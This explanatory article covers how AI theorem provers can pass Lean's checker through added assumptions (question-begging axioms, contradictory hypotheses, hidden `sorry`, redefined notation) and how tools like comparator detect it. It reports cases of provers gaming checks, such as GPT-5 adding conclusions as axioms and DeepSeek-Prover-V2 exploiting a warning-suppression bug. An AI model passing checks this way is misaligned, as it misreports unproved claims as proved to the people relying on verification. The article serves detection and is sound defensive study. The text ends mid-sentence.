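# How AI provers can pass a proof checker by adding assumptions, and how to detect it

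## What a proof checker accepts, and where an added assumption can enter

A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical statements and proofs that people or AI systems have written in a formal language. Examples are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (known as Coq until 2025), and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. For decades, people wrote formal proofs by hand, which was slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres in space, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now write formal proofs too. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, is 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days to generate.

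Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so people rely on the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean users, faced with an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, turned to a checking program that Breitner had only just created. That was sensible, but a pass confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions the checker receives. It doesn't establish whether those assumptions are true, consistent with each other, or permitted by anybody. An AI system rewarded for passing the checker can therefore succeed without doing the mathematics, by adding assumptions that contradict each other or an assumption that already contains the conclusion. The checker will correctly accept the result, because the conclusion does follow from those assumptions.

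### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Suppose someone wants a proof of a claim written in ordinary mathematical language (the source claim). A person or an AI system must first translate it into the formal language. This translation is the target statement, and it is faithful if it means the same as the source claim.

Defining a statement in Lean does not prove it. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who believe they have proved something in Lean, points out that a user can define and name the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 and mistake the definition for a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) defines a statement named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n from 3 upwards. The definition compiles, but no proof of the statement ever will, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³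 = 0³ makes the statement false. It can be fixed by adding hypotheses, which are conditions in a theorem's statement under which its conclusion is claimed to hold. Here, the hypotheses are that a, b and c are positive. The source claim includes these conditions, so adding them is not suspicious, but adding a hypothesis that the source claim does not include would be a problem.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) treats a statement in Lean as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement as a program of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. To write one, a prover assumes A, builds a proof of B from it, and then discharges the assumption, so that A is no longer taken for granted but becomes the "if" of the finished statement. Similarly, a proof of "for every number n, such and such" is a function that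 takes a number and returns a proof of the claim for that number. Checking a proof then means checking that a program has the type its author declared.

The kernel does that last check. It is only about a couple of thousand lines long, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. A much larger layer of software around it, the elaborator, turns the typed text into a complete proof program, runs the automated proof steps that Lean users call tactics, and fills in whatever the author left out. The elaborator has bugs, but they matter little as long as the kernel rechecks all of its output. For the same reason, a language model that proposes proofs does not need to be reliable.

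What does acceptance mean, then? According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the check marks beside a finished theorem in the editor mean that the kernel has accepted a proof which follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports. An axiom is a statement that someone has declared true without proof, and that every later proof may use. Logicians write

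Γ ⊢ C

for "C follows from Γ", where Γ is the list of assumptions. The kernel vouches for the whole expression. A headline that an AI system has proved C drops the left-hand side.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, describes the kernel's check as one step in a longer process. The kernel does not certify the earlier steps, where the informal problem may be wrong or its translation unfaithful, or the later step, where somebody counts and reports the result.

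The kernel can have bugs, and Breitner describes a short spike of them in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. The usual remedy is to run several independently written checkers on the same proof. This doesn't help against added assumptions, because even a kernel without bugs accepts them, and so would all 36 checkers that Breitner counts in Lean's public comparison of such programs.

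Many assumptions inside a proof are legitimate. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) distinguishes them well from illegitimate ones in its rules for an AI prover. The prover may not add an unproved assumption or use the theorem as its own proof. It may introduce a hypothesis that the goal requires, split into cases, argue by induction, or argue by contradiction. Each permitted move involves a temporary assumption. In a proof by contradiction, for example, the prover assumes the opposite of the goal and removes that assumption by deriving an absurdity. An added assumption remains when the proof is complete, either in Γ or among the conditions in the theorem's statement. The term "added assumption" covers any hypothesis, axiom or built-in condition that the source claim does not grant.

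### Two facts of logic

A provable conclusion stays provable when an assumption is added. If Γ ⊢ C, then Γ, H ⊢ C for any H, because the old proof still works without using H. Logicians call this monotonicity. Everyday reasoning lacks this property, since someone who concludes that a bird can fly will take it back on learning that the bird is a penguin. In a proof assistant, an AI system that adds an assumption keeps every proof that was open to it before and may gain new ones. If the system is judged only on whether its proof passes, there is no penalty for adding the assumption.

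The other fact is that every statement follows from a contradiction. Let P and Q be any two statements, even unrelated ones.

1. P. (Assumption.)
2. Not P. (Assumption.)
3. P or Q. (From line 1, since an "or" holds as soon as one side does.)
4. Q. (From lines 3 and 2: one of the two holds, and it is not P.)

Logicians call this explosion. Lean's library has it ready-made under the name `absurd`, so the entire derivation fits on one line:

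```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P) (h' : ¬P) : Q := absurd h h'
```

*The Math Is Haunted*, from overreacted, shows beginners how a single bad axiom can make 2 + 2 = 6 provable. Because 2 + 2 ≠ 6 is still provable too, anything can then be proved. Deleting the axiom breaks the proof of 2 + 2 = 6. Mathematicians have also worked from contradictory assumptions by accident. Russell's paradox exposed a contradiction in the set theory of 1901, and Lean's type theory descends from one of the repairs, as Hales recounts.

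By monotonicity, adding assumptions to Γ cannot remove a contradiction, even if those assumptions are true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a single axiom that introduces one in an imported file makes every statement provable for everyone who builds on that file.

### Three ways for a pass to mislead

Some notation helps to pin down what goes wrong. Let the source claim be that every case x in some domain D has the property C(x). Any condition that the source claim itself sets, such as "n is positive", belongs to D. Let T be what a reader grants without argument, namely Lean's logic with its three standard axioms and the theorems in its library. The theorem that got past the kernel then has the form

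T, A ⊢ for every x in D, if H(x) then C(x)

where A holds the added axioms and H(x) the added hypotheses. With both of them empty, this is the source claim.

Assumptions are contradictory when they cannot all hold, either because T and A together prove something false or because no x in D satisfies H(x). Contradictory assumptions have no model, meaning no concrete case or structure in which all of them are true. A theorem whose hypotheses can never all hold is called vacuous. It is true but applies to no case.

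An assumption is question-begging when it states the conclusion or assumes all of the hard part of proving it. In the extreme case, H(x) is identical to C(x), or A contains the source claim word for word. Other cases have no clean logical definition, so we have to judge how much work remains between H and C, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Implication is too broad a test, because every theorem with this hypothesis and conclusion proves that H(x) implies C(x). Equivalence is also too broad, because proving that two conditions are equivalent is often real mathematics.

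Finally, an added assumption can narrow the claim. If only some cases in D satisfy H(x), the theorem covers only those cases, which are usually the easier ones. The lecture notes call such a statement over-constrained.

A proof that passes the checker by relying on contradictory assumptions, or by assuming what it was meant to prove, is a vacuous success and gives the source claim no support. Narrowing is less serious because the proof still establishes part of the claim, but it is harmful when someone reports that part as the whole claim.

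None of this depends on what the AI system was trying to do. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studies models that translate English logic puzzles into Lean and then prove the answers. It also defines gaming by its outcome, counting a translation error if it lets a proof compile that a faithful translation would not have allowed. The errors it lists include inventing an axiom, stating the conclusion as an axiom and inducing a contradiction. A less obvious one is the dropped antecedent, where the model deletes a condition from one of the puzzle's premises and so assumes something stronger. For example, the puzzle's premise might be that everyone who studies passes, while the Lean version is that everyone passes.

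### A false claim with four accepted proofs

Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. It looks convincing. The values start 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, and they are prime for every n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 the run ends:

40² + 40 + 41 = 40 · 41 + 41 = 41 · 41 = 1681

So the claim is false. In Lean, with its main library Mathlib, the target statement is

```lean
theorem claim (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)
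```

`ℕ` is the type of natural numbers. Everything between the theorem's name and the colon before the conclusion is given, and a proof would follow `:=`. No proof of this statement exists unless Lean's logic is broken. The four theorems below have the same conclusion, and the kernel accepts all of them.

Variant A declares the claim as an axiom and cites it.

```lean
axiom prime_values : ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)

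theorem claim_A (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) :=
  prime_values n
```

In plain words: n² + n + 41 is always prime, because it is always prime. The theorem's own line looks exactly like the target statement, and the whole fault lies in the line above it. This axiom is question-begging, and since the claim happens to be false, it is contradictory as well. Two more lines bring the contradiction out:

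```lean
theorem disaster : False :=
  absurd (prime_values 40) (by norm_num)
```

The axiom implies that 1681 is prime, while `norm_num`, a tactic for calculating with numbers, proves that it is not. This contradiction is a matter of luck. If someone had declared a true but unproved conjecture as an axiom, the axiom would still assume what was supposed to be proved, but there would be no contradiction to find.

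Variant B adds two hypotheses about n.

```lean
theorem claim_B (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : Odd n) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  exfalso
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h₁   -- n = a + a
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := h₂   -- n = 2 * b + 1
  omega
```

The theorem is that if n is both even and odd, then n² + n + 41 is prime. The line `exfalso` changes the goal from proving primality to deriving a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The next two lines write n as a + a and as 2b + 1, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, confirms that no number is both, so the theorem is vacuous. The proof doesn't use the polynomial, and it would work just as well if the conclusion were that n² + n + 41 is not prime, or that n is a perfect square.

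Variant C assumes the conclusion for the number in hand.

```lean
theorem claim_C (n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := h
```

In plain words, the theorem is that if n² + n + 41 is prime, then n² + n + 41 is prime. The hypothesis is not contradictory. It holds for n = 0, n = 1 and many other numbers, so a search for a case that satisfies it succeeds at once. The problem is that it holds in exactly the cases where the conclusion does. If Variant C instead assumed that m² + m + 41 is prime for every number m, the hypothesis would be false and the theorem would be vacuous.

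Variant D restricts n.

```lean
theorem claim_D (n : ℕ) (h : n < 40) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num
```

The theorem is that n² + n + 41 is prime whenever n is below 40. The proof is valid and checks each of the forty cases. If the 40 is changed to 41, Lean rejects the proof because the new case, n = 40, is false. The theorem therefore covers only forty of the infinitely many cases in the source claim, and it leaves out n = 40, the case that matters most.

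The lecture notes show how a file can compile and still mislead. Their example is the claim that every prime above 2 is odd, written as a Lean theorem about a prime p with the extra hypothesis that p = 4. Lean accepts the theorem, but 4 is not prime, so the theorem applies to no number. Real cases are rarely this obvious, though some come close.

### Where an assumption can sit

The added assumption is easy to see in the four variants because it is within a few lines of the theorem. In a large project, it may be in another file or have a misleading name. Reviewers should look for added assumptions in six places.

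The most direct way to add an assumption is to declare an axiom, which the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes as a postulated constant. Lean requires only that an axiom be a well-formed statement, so it accepts false axioms as well as true ones. Axioms also have legitimate uses, such as exploring what an idea would imply before spending months proving it. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms that Lean itself supplies: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Quot.sound` (for quotients) and `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice). Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses, and a single command lists them.

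The axiom can come from the problem file rather than the AI system. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that if the file already contains an axiom stating P, any prover can "solve" P by citing it. Their automatic check for axioms and unfinished proofs raised 199 findings in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems.

An unproved lemma can also add an assumption. A Lean user who wants to leave a proof for later can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then prints a warning, records the gap as an axiom named `sorryAx`, and lets later proofs cite the lemma as if it had been proved. A theorem that cites the lemma shows the usual check marks and no warning of its own, even if its only hard step is in an unfinished lemma in another file. For this reason, Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark makers to state open problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which has Lean check that a statement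 is well formed but doesn't let later proofs cite it.

A theorem's own hypotheses, as in variants B, C and D, are in plain sight, but a fault in them can still go unnoticed. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of entry 7.13.5 in the DLMF, a standard reference work on mathematical functions, whose statement passed as faithful after a translation back into ordinary language. Reviewers discovered that two of the hypotheses contradicted each other only when they went through the proof. One concerned the completeness of the zeros of the Fresnel integrals and the other their ordering, and each sounded reasonable alone. An earlier version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark for combinatorics, had a similar flaw. It included the hypothesis that a sequence had no smaller period, but under the formal definition Lean could trivially prove that it had one.

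Lean's conventions can also make a sensible hypothesis impossible to satisfy. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a hypothesis that m − n is negative can never hold for natural numbers m and n. A reader thinking of ordinary integers will not see anything wrong with it.

Hypotheses can also be declared above the theorem. A `variable` line near the top of a file declares objects and conditions so that authors need not repeat them in every theorem. Current versions of Lean attach such a condition to a theorem if the theorem's statement mentions it or an `include` line lists it, and they attach some conditions about mathematical structure automatically. If the two hypotheses of variant B are moved into such lines, the theorem's own text is again identical to the target statement, but the full statement that Lean prints on request contains the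 attached hypotheses. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, lists inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as one of the simple ways an AI-written proof can look believable when it is not, and adds that such tricks had been rare up to then.

Something similar can happen by accident. When the `autoImplicit` setting is on, Lean assumes that an undeclared symbol is a missing parameter and adds it. A language model that mistypes a variable can therefore produce a theorem about an unrelated object in a file that still compiles.

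Structures and type classes take the condition one step further out of view. A structure bundles data with conditions on the data. A type class is a structure that Lean looks up by itself, which is how it knows, for instance, that the integers form a ring. Both are everywhere in formal mathematics. Here is variant D again, with its bound inside a structure:

```lean
structure Index where
  val : ℕ
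  small : val < 40

theorem claim_D' (n : Index) : Nat.Prime (n.val^2 + n.val + 41) :=
  claim_D n.val n.small
```

The theorem now reads as a claim about every index n, and a reader has to look up `Index` to learn that there are only forty. A class can also contain an impossible condition, in which case nobody can supply an instance (an object that meets the condition). The lecture notes report a case from a formalization of a paper on elementary functions, where some corollaries depend on a class called `EDLTranscendenceBarrier` for which the project contains no instance. Those corollaries are logically sound but possibly vacuous, and the project labels them that way. A missing instance doesn't prove that the condition is impossible, since the result may depend on a hard theorem that hasn't been proved yet, but it gives the reviewer a reason to ask whether an instance can exist.

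Assumptions added through altered definitions and notation are the hardest to see, because they change what the words and symbols in a theorem mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example in which a local declaration makes the plus sign stand for multiplication. Lean then accepts the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The project builds, a second run through the kernel finds no fault, the list of axioms shows nothing unusual, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Rute stresses that this is not a bug in the kernel, which checked a true statement about multiplication. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on cloud tools for Lean, notes more generally that custom macros, tactics and other extensions give a file many ways to compile without proving the intended statement. Comparing the result with an independently written reference statement protects against this.

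The milder form relies on a faulty definition rather than tricks with symbols. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a paper on a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists a fault in which a definition sets the central concept of a problem equal to `True`, Lean's name for the statement that always holds. Any theorem that concludes that something has this property is then empty, though it looks fine. In the running example, a home-made definition of "prime" that every positive number satisfies would have the same effect. In *Vibe coding safety*, Buhai (2025) asked other Lean users what to watch for in an AI-written proof that contained no `sorry` and no extra axioms. Philippe Duchon replied that the main pitfalls were probably statements and definitions that do not express what the user meant.

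Reading the definitions can be a large job. According to Xena, the statement in the AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and nobody is known to claim to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. Xena considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This evidence has some force, because a slip that left out one of the sporadic groups would make the classification false, and the proof would fail. But it would not reveal a slip that made the statement easier to prove.

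In the table, "full statement" means the one that Lean prints on request, and the axiom column leaves out the three standard axioms.

| Where the assumption sits | Trace in the theorem as typed | Trace in the full statement | Trace in the list of axioms | What the reviewer has to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom declaration (variant A) | None in the statement; the proof may cite the axiom | None | The axiom's name | The `axiom` line, possibly in an imported file |
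| Unproved lemma left in scope | None in the statement; the proof may cite the lemma | None | `sorryAx`, if the proof depends on the lemma | The lemma itself, where Lean prints a warning |
| Theorem hypothesis (variants B, C, D) | The hypothesis | The hypothesis | None | The statement, read against the source claim |
| `variable` line above the theorem | Often none | The hypothesis | None | The `variable` and `include` lines higher up |
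| Field of a structure or type class | The name of the structure or class, unless a `variable` line supplies it | The name only | None | The definition, and any instance of it |
| Altered definition or notation | None; the statement looks ordinary | Often none | None | Every definition and notation the statement uses |

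## How often AI provers add assumptions, and when

An AI prover can attempt the same theorem thousands of times, and people usually look only at the attempts that pass the checker. Proofs with added assumptions can therefore make up most of the results people see, even if they rarely pass.

### How selection multiplies a rare fault

The numbers here are invented for illustration. A prover is working on a hard theorem. One attempt in 10,000 yields an honest proof, and one in 1,000 is a vacuous success (an empty pass, for short). If h is the honest rate and e the empty rate, the empty share of the accepted results is

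e / (e + h) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

So about 91% of the accepted results don't prove the theorem because they rely on an added assumption, even though only 0.1% of the prover's attempts pass the checker this way.

Now let the prover make 5,000 independent attempts. The chance of at least one pass of each kind is

honest: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 39%

empty: 1 − (1 − 0.001)^5000 ≈ 99.3%

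The run will almost certainly produce something that passes, and more likely than not it will contain no honest proof at all.

A filter helps, but less than its accuracy suggests. If it catches 99% of empty passes and never rejects an honest proof, e falls to 0.00001 and the empty share of accepted results falls to about 9%. Reducing that share to 1% would take a filter that catches 99.9%. The difficulty of the theorem matters just as much. If honest proofs are ten times rarer, at one in 100,000, the 99% filter leaves half of the accepted results empty.

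If a claim is false, h is zero and every pass is empty, however good the filter. The 99% filter cuts the chance that at least one empty pass gets through to about 5% over 5,000 attempts, but that chance rises to 63% over 100,000 attempts. For an open conjecture, nobody knows beforehand whether h is zero.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has found a trick tends to repeat it, and a filter misses certain kinds of fault every time. But the number of attempts is realistic, since *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for up to 8,192 attempts per problem.

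### Logic puzzles in a single pass

Rates are hard to obtain because someone has to examine the accepted proofs to find those that pass only because of added assumptions. Kim and colleagues did this for their logic puzzles, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. A model had to translate a puzzle's premises into Lean axioms and its conclusion into a theorem, try to prove the theorem or its negation, and answer True, False or Uncertain. Because the model writes every axiom itself, it can easily add an extra one. Lean's list of axioms doesn't reveal the addition, because a faithful solution also contains axioms.

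In the single-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together, under one of three conditions. The baseline condition didn't specify which answer to prove. In the directed condition, the model had to prove True in one run and False in another, and could report Failure if it found no proof. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one direction can succeed, so a puzzle that a model proves both ways should be checked. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example of a failure. Kim and colleagues ran everything three times, and each time the model could revise code that didn't compile.

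Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled. In the baseline condition, the models answered Uncertain in 27–43% of cases, and when they answered True or False, they were right 94–98% of the time. When told which answer to prove, they reported Failure in 40–76% of cases. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the formalization as faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong answers it reviewed.

Depending on the model and condition, between 7 and 11 puzzles came out both True and False, partly because seven FOLIO puzzles had contradictory premises. In one, James works in the lab and also doesn't. Even a faithful translation of such premises can prove anything. Without the faulty puzzles, the range was 0 to 4.

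Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming in single-pass generation. That seems fair, with two qualifications. First, the nudge did have an effect. Among the wrong answers that the judge examined, 17 of 49 (35%) had an unfaithful formalization in the nudged condition, against 12 of 75 (16%) in the other two conditions. These numbers are small, but the difference is in the worrying direction. Second, each model had only about 4,500 single-pass runs, so a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have turned up four or five times. A study of this size can rule out frequent gaming, but not gaming at the rates in the invented example.

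### When the translation came first

The two-stage design separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then received this file and the English puzzle, and was told to supply the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. It could still change them, because it wrote out the whole file again.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 two-stage runs (about 12%). Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the puzzles were faulty, and had the judge classify the other 105.

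| What GPT-5's added axiom did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stated the conclusion | 59 |
| Supplied common knowledge that the premises left out | 17 |
| Asserted something with no basis in the premises or common sense | 13 |
| Created a contradiction | 12 |
| Mistranslated a premise | 2 |
| Nothing wrong, in the judge's view | 2 |

The 59 are clear cases of assuming the conclusion. The 17 are more debatable because people also fill in obvious steps when they read a puzzle.

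The experiment's design probably explains much of why GPT-5 adds assumptions so much more often here than in a single pass. Of the 203 FOLIO conclusions, 131 are false or undecided given the premises, and a theorem that faithfully states such a conclusion has no proof. GPT-5 could still answer False or Uncertain, but the only worked example in the prompt was a successful proof, and it couldn't go back and restate the theorem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have induced some of the unfaithfulness. The 12% rate is therefore closer to what happens when a prover must finish a proof that may not exist, and shouldn't be expected in ordinary use.

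GPT-5 added axioms in 88 puzzles, and in 73 of them it did so in only some runs. In those 73, the runs with an added axiom took 2.06 tries on average at the proof stage, against 1.31 for the runs without one. This suggests that GPT-5 added the axiom as a fallback after a proof had failed to compile, but the evidence is only a correlation. The first-stage translation of the same puzzle often changed from run to run ("someone" became "everyone" in one instance), so the runs with an added axiom may have started from a theorem that was harder to prove.

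DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked axioms. Its errors were mistranslated premises in the first stage. Puzzle 177 shows the difference. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Getting from the premise to the conclusion requires a bridging rule that whoever won the most medals in a place won the most at any event held there.

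GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a fact about a place, and couldn't reach the conclusion. In the second stage, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of the bridging rule. The file compiled, so a pipeline that counts compiled proofs would have recorded a success, but GPT-5 answered Uncertain, which would not have misled a reader. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a fact about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The one-step proof compiled, and DeepSeek-R1 answered True, which matched the answer key.

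Comparing the two stages exposes GPT-5's axiom but not the fault in DeepSeek-R1's file, which was there from the start. The judge missed that fault too. Kim and colleagues checked 50 flagged cases by hand and found six errors that the judge had missed. They also note that correct answers may rest on unfaithful translations that none of their signals would detect, so their counts are probably too low. The puzzles are short and involve little mathematics, and both models date from 2025, well before the systems that wrote the long proofs of late 2026.

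### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 episode

The best-documented case from a prover trained against Lean began in April 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ren and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training increases the likelihood of those that are rewarded. In each round, they sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. Each proof received a reward of 1 if it passed the Lean check and 0 if it didn't.

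Ren and colleagues reported a surprising result under the heading of skill discovery. On PutnamBench, a collection of 658 problems from a university competition, the large version of their model (671 billion parameters) solved 49 problems. The small version (7 billion) solved another 13, bringing the total to 62. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, an obscure function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and the large model never did.

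Within a day or so, Lean users noticed that both of the small model's proofs in the paper's appendix relied on the tactic `apply?`. Wang Jingting pointed this out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might help. If none of them proves the goal, it lists suggestions and closes the goal with a `sorry`.

One of the two proofs concerns a square matrix of size n whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The claim is that if it contains an a-by-b block of 1s, then ab ≤ n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print the model's proof, which boils down to this:

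1. ab equals `Cardinal.toNat` of ab.
2. That is at most `Cardinal.toNat` of n. (By `apply?`.)
3. That equals n.

Step 2 is the whole problem, and the proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

Lean should have warned that the proof contained a `sorry`, and Zhu (2025) explains why it didn't in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*. `apply?` had inserted a kind of `sorry` that Lean uses after it has already reported an error. Lean suppresses further errors that involve such a placeholder, to avoid reporting the same problem twice, but `apply?` had not reported an error. `Cardinal.toNat` then caused a real error about universes, the levels into which Lean sorts its types. Lean suppressed the message, but the error still stopped processing before Lean could send the theorem to the kernel or print the warning about `sorry`. DeepSeek's checking apparently relied on Lean's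 messages, so it accepted the proof when none appeared.

The kernel did not accept anything here, true or false. Kim Morrison, replying to Zhu, called the problem a user-interface bug and said that any AI pipeline should check that the theorem it reports as proved exists. A program that Rob Lewis had written to grade students' homework made this check and returned "Declaration not found in submission".

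Tests in Zhu's thread show that the fault behind DeepSeek's proofs was present in Lean up to version 4.12.0 and gone in 4.13.0, after a change to when Lean checks universes. DeepSeek was using 4.9.0. Zhu then found a related fault, in a different kind of declaration, that was still present in May 2025. Lean 4.20.0 fixed it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite this later fix, which explains why they say the fault affected all versions before 4.20.0.

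Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms would have caught the faulty proofs, as long as the pipeline treated the message "unknown constant" as a failure. On DeepSeek's version of Lean, the command prints this message for one of the faulty theorems because the theorem doesn't exist. A script that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would have let the proofs through. Rute at first wrote in Jiang's thread that the command would have shown nothing suspicious. That was true of a similar example on version 4.19.0, where a separate fault made the command report no axioms for a theorem that contained a `sorry`, although Lean also printed an error. Wieser (2025) suggested at the time that Lean's rechecking tool should reject non-standard axioms, and Zhu warned in reply that a program which already did this used the same unreliable function.

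Most of the headline result survived rechecking. DeepSeek had also released 439 solutions to miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. Forum users rechecked them and found one faulty proof, which used `apply?` to skip the main step of the problem, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. George Tsoukalas of PutnamBench rechecked the large model's 49 solutions and all passed, but two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems, so the count became 47. In its revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the fault on several PutnamBench problems and attributed none of this to the large one. However, the large model may have written the faulty miniF2F proof, because DeepSeek withdrew that proof and lowered a count in a table of the large model's results by one. According to the table's original caption, those results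 were collected over the course of training, so it's not certain which model wrote the proof.

These figures fit the pattern in the invented example. On problems that the models could mostly solve, one accepted proof in 439 was faulty. For the 13 problems that only the small model had "solved", DeepSeek chose to print two proofs. Both were faulty, and Zhu suspected the same of every other proof that used `Cardinal.toNat`.

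### Rare so far, or bound to grow?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude from the episode that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. A pass-or-fail reward is the same for an honest proof and for one that passes the check without proving anything, so training reinforces both, and on hard problems the empty proof may be the only one to reinforce. Learning an honest proof also mostly helps with similar theorems, whereas a trick that fools the check may work on many unrelated ones. DeepSeek's earlier prover offers a little support, since its checking had the same gap but only the later model exploited it. Huajian Xin, who worked on the earlier prover, said in Jiang's thread that its checking also relied on Lean's warnings, but that `apply?` had not appeared in any of its proofs.

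Stronger evidence comes from outside theorem proving. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models labelled examples and asked for the general rule behind the labels. Their basic check tested only whether the answer reproduced the labels, so a model could pass by listing each example's label instead of finding a rule. To catch this, they also checked the same answer on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list of memorised cases fails. Models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, took the shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, did not. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the training caused the difference, but the split is what the pessimistic view predicts.

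The same model, GPT-5, rarely cheated in the single-pass logic puzzles, where it could answer Uncertain or Failure and wasn't being trained on the outcome. In theory, too, cheating doesn't necessarily increase with training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the conditions under which training against a fixed, imperfect check raises the reward while correctness falls. Under other conditions, training can improve both.

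The evidence that this behaviour is rare comes mostly from experience with Lean. Rute, for example, remarked that tricks of this kind had been rare up to 2025. Rute was also surprised that DeepSeek's model hadn't used `apply?` far more, since it could "solve" anything. One likely reason is that `apply?` alone triggers the warning, so the model also needed something like `Cardinal.toNat` to suppress it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave the small DeepSeek model and another prover 20 benchmark problems whose formal statements were unprovable because of errors. Anything that passed could not have been a real proof, and neither prover got a pass.

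But in that test, as in most benchmarks, the prover was given the statement and supplied only the proof, which rules out most of the ways to add an assumption. Low rates under those conditions are weak evidence of how often a prover adds assumptions when it writes its own definitions and statement for an open problem. The statement given to a prover can also be faulty. DeepSeek's revised paper describes how its model proved the flawed CombiBench problem by exploiting the inconsistency in the problem's hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the trivial proof appeared.

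The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns individual attempts and the other concerns how training and selection affect them. The evidence so far suggests that provers add assumptions in a small share of attempts when the statement is fixed and the problem is within their ability, but that empty passes make up a much larger share of all passes when honest proofs are scarce. Whether training makes this worse depends largely on what the check accepts. A mechanical comparison with the locked file would have rejected all 107 of GPT-5's additions, and training doesn't reinforce additions that earn no reward.

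## Fixing the statement before the prover starts

Comparing a submission with a locked file works for mathematical proofs in general, not only for logic puzzles. Someone other than the prover writes the target statement. A program then checks that the submission proves exactly that statement and uses only axioms from an agreed list. As long as the target statement is right, the prover can't add an assumption without failing the check.

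Lean's official tool for this is comparator. Henrik Böving wrote it at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and explained the design in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum. He designed it on the assumption that the target statement is trustworthy and that the submission may be "arbitrarily evil". The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks, and recommends comparator as the gold standard for both.

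### How comparator checks a submission

The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which contains the target statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. For the claim about n² + n + 41, `Challenge.lean` would be:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem claim (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := sorry
```

The prover submits a separate file, `Solution.lean`, which repeats the theorem under the same name and supplies a proof. A short configuration file tells comparator what to check:

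```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["claim"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The permitted axioms here are Lean's three standard ones, and the last line turns on nanoda, a second kernel. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, a run has six steps:

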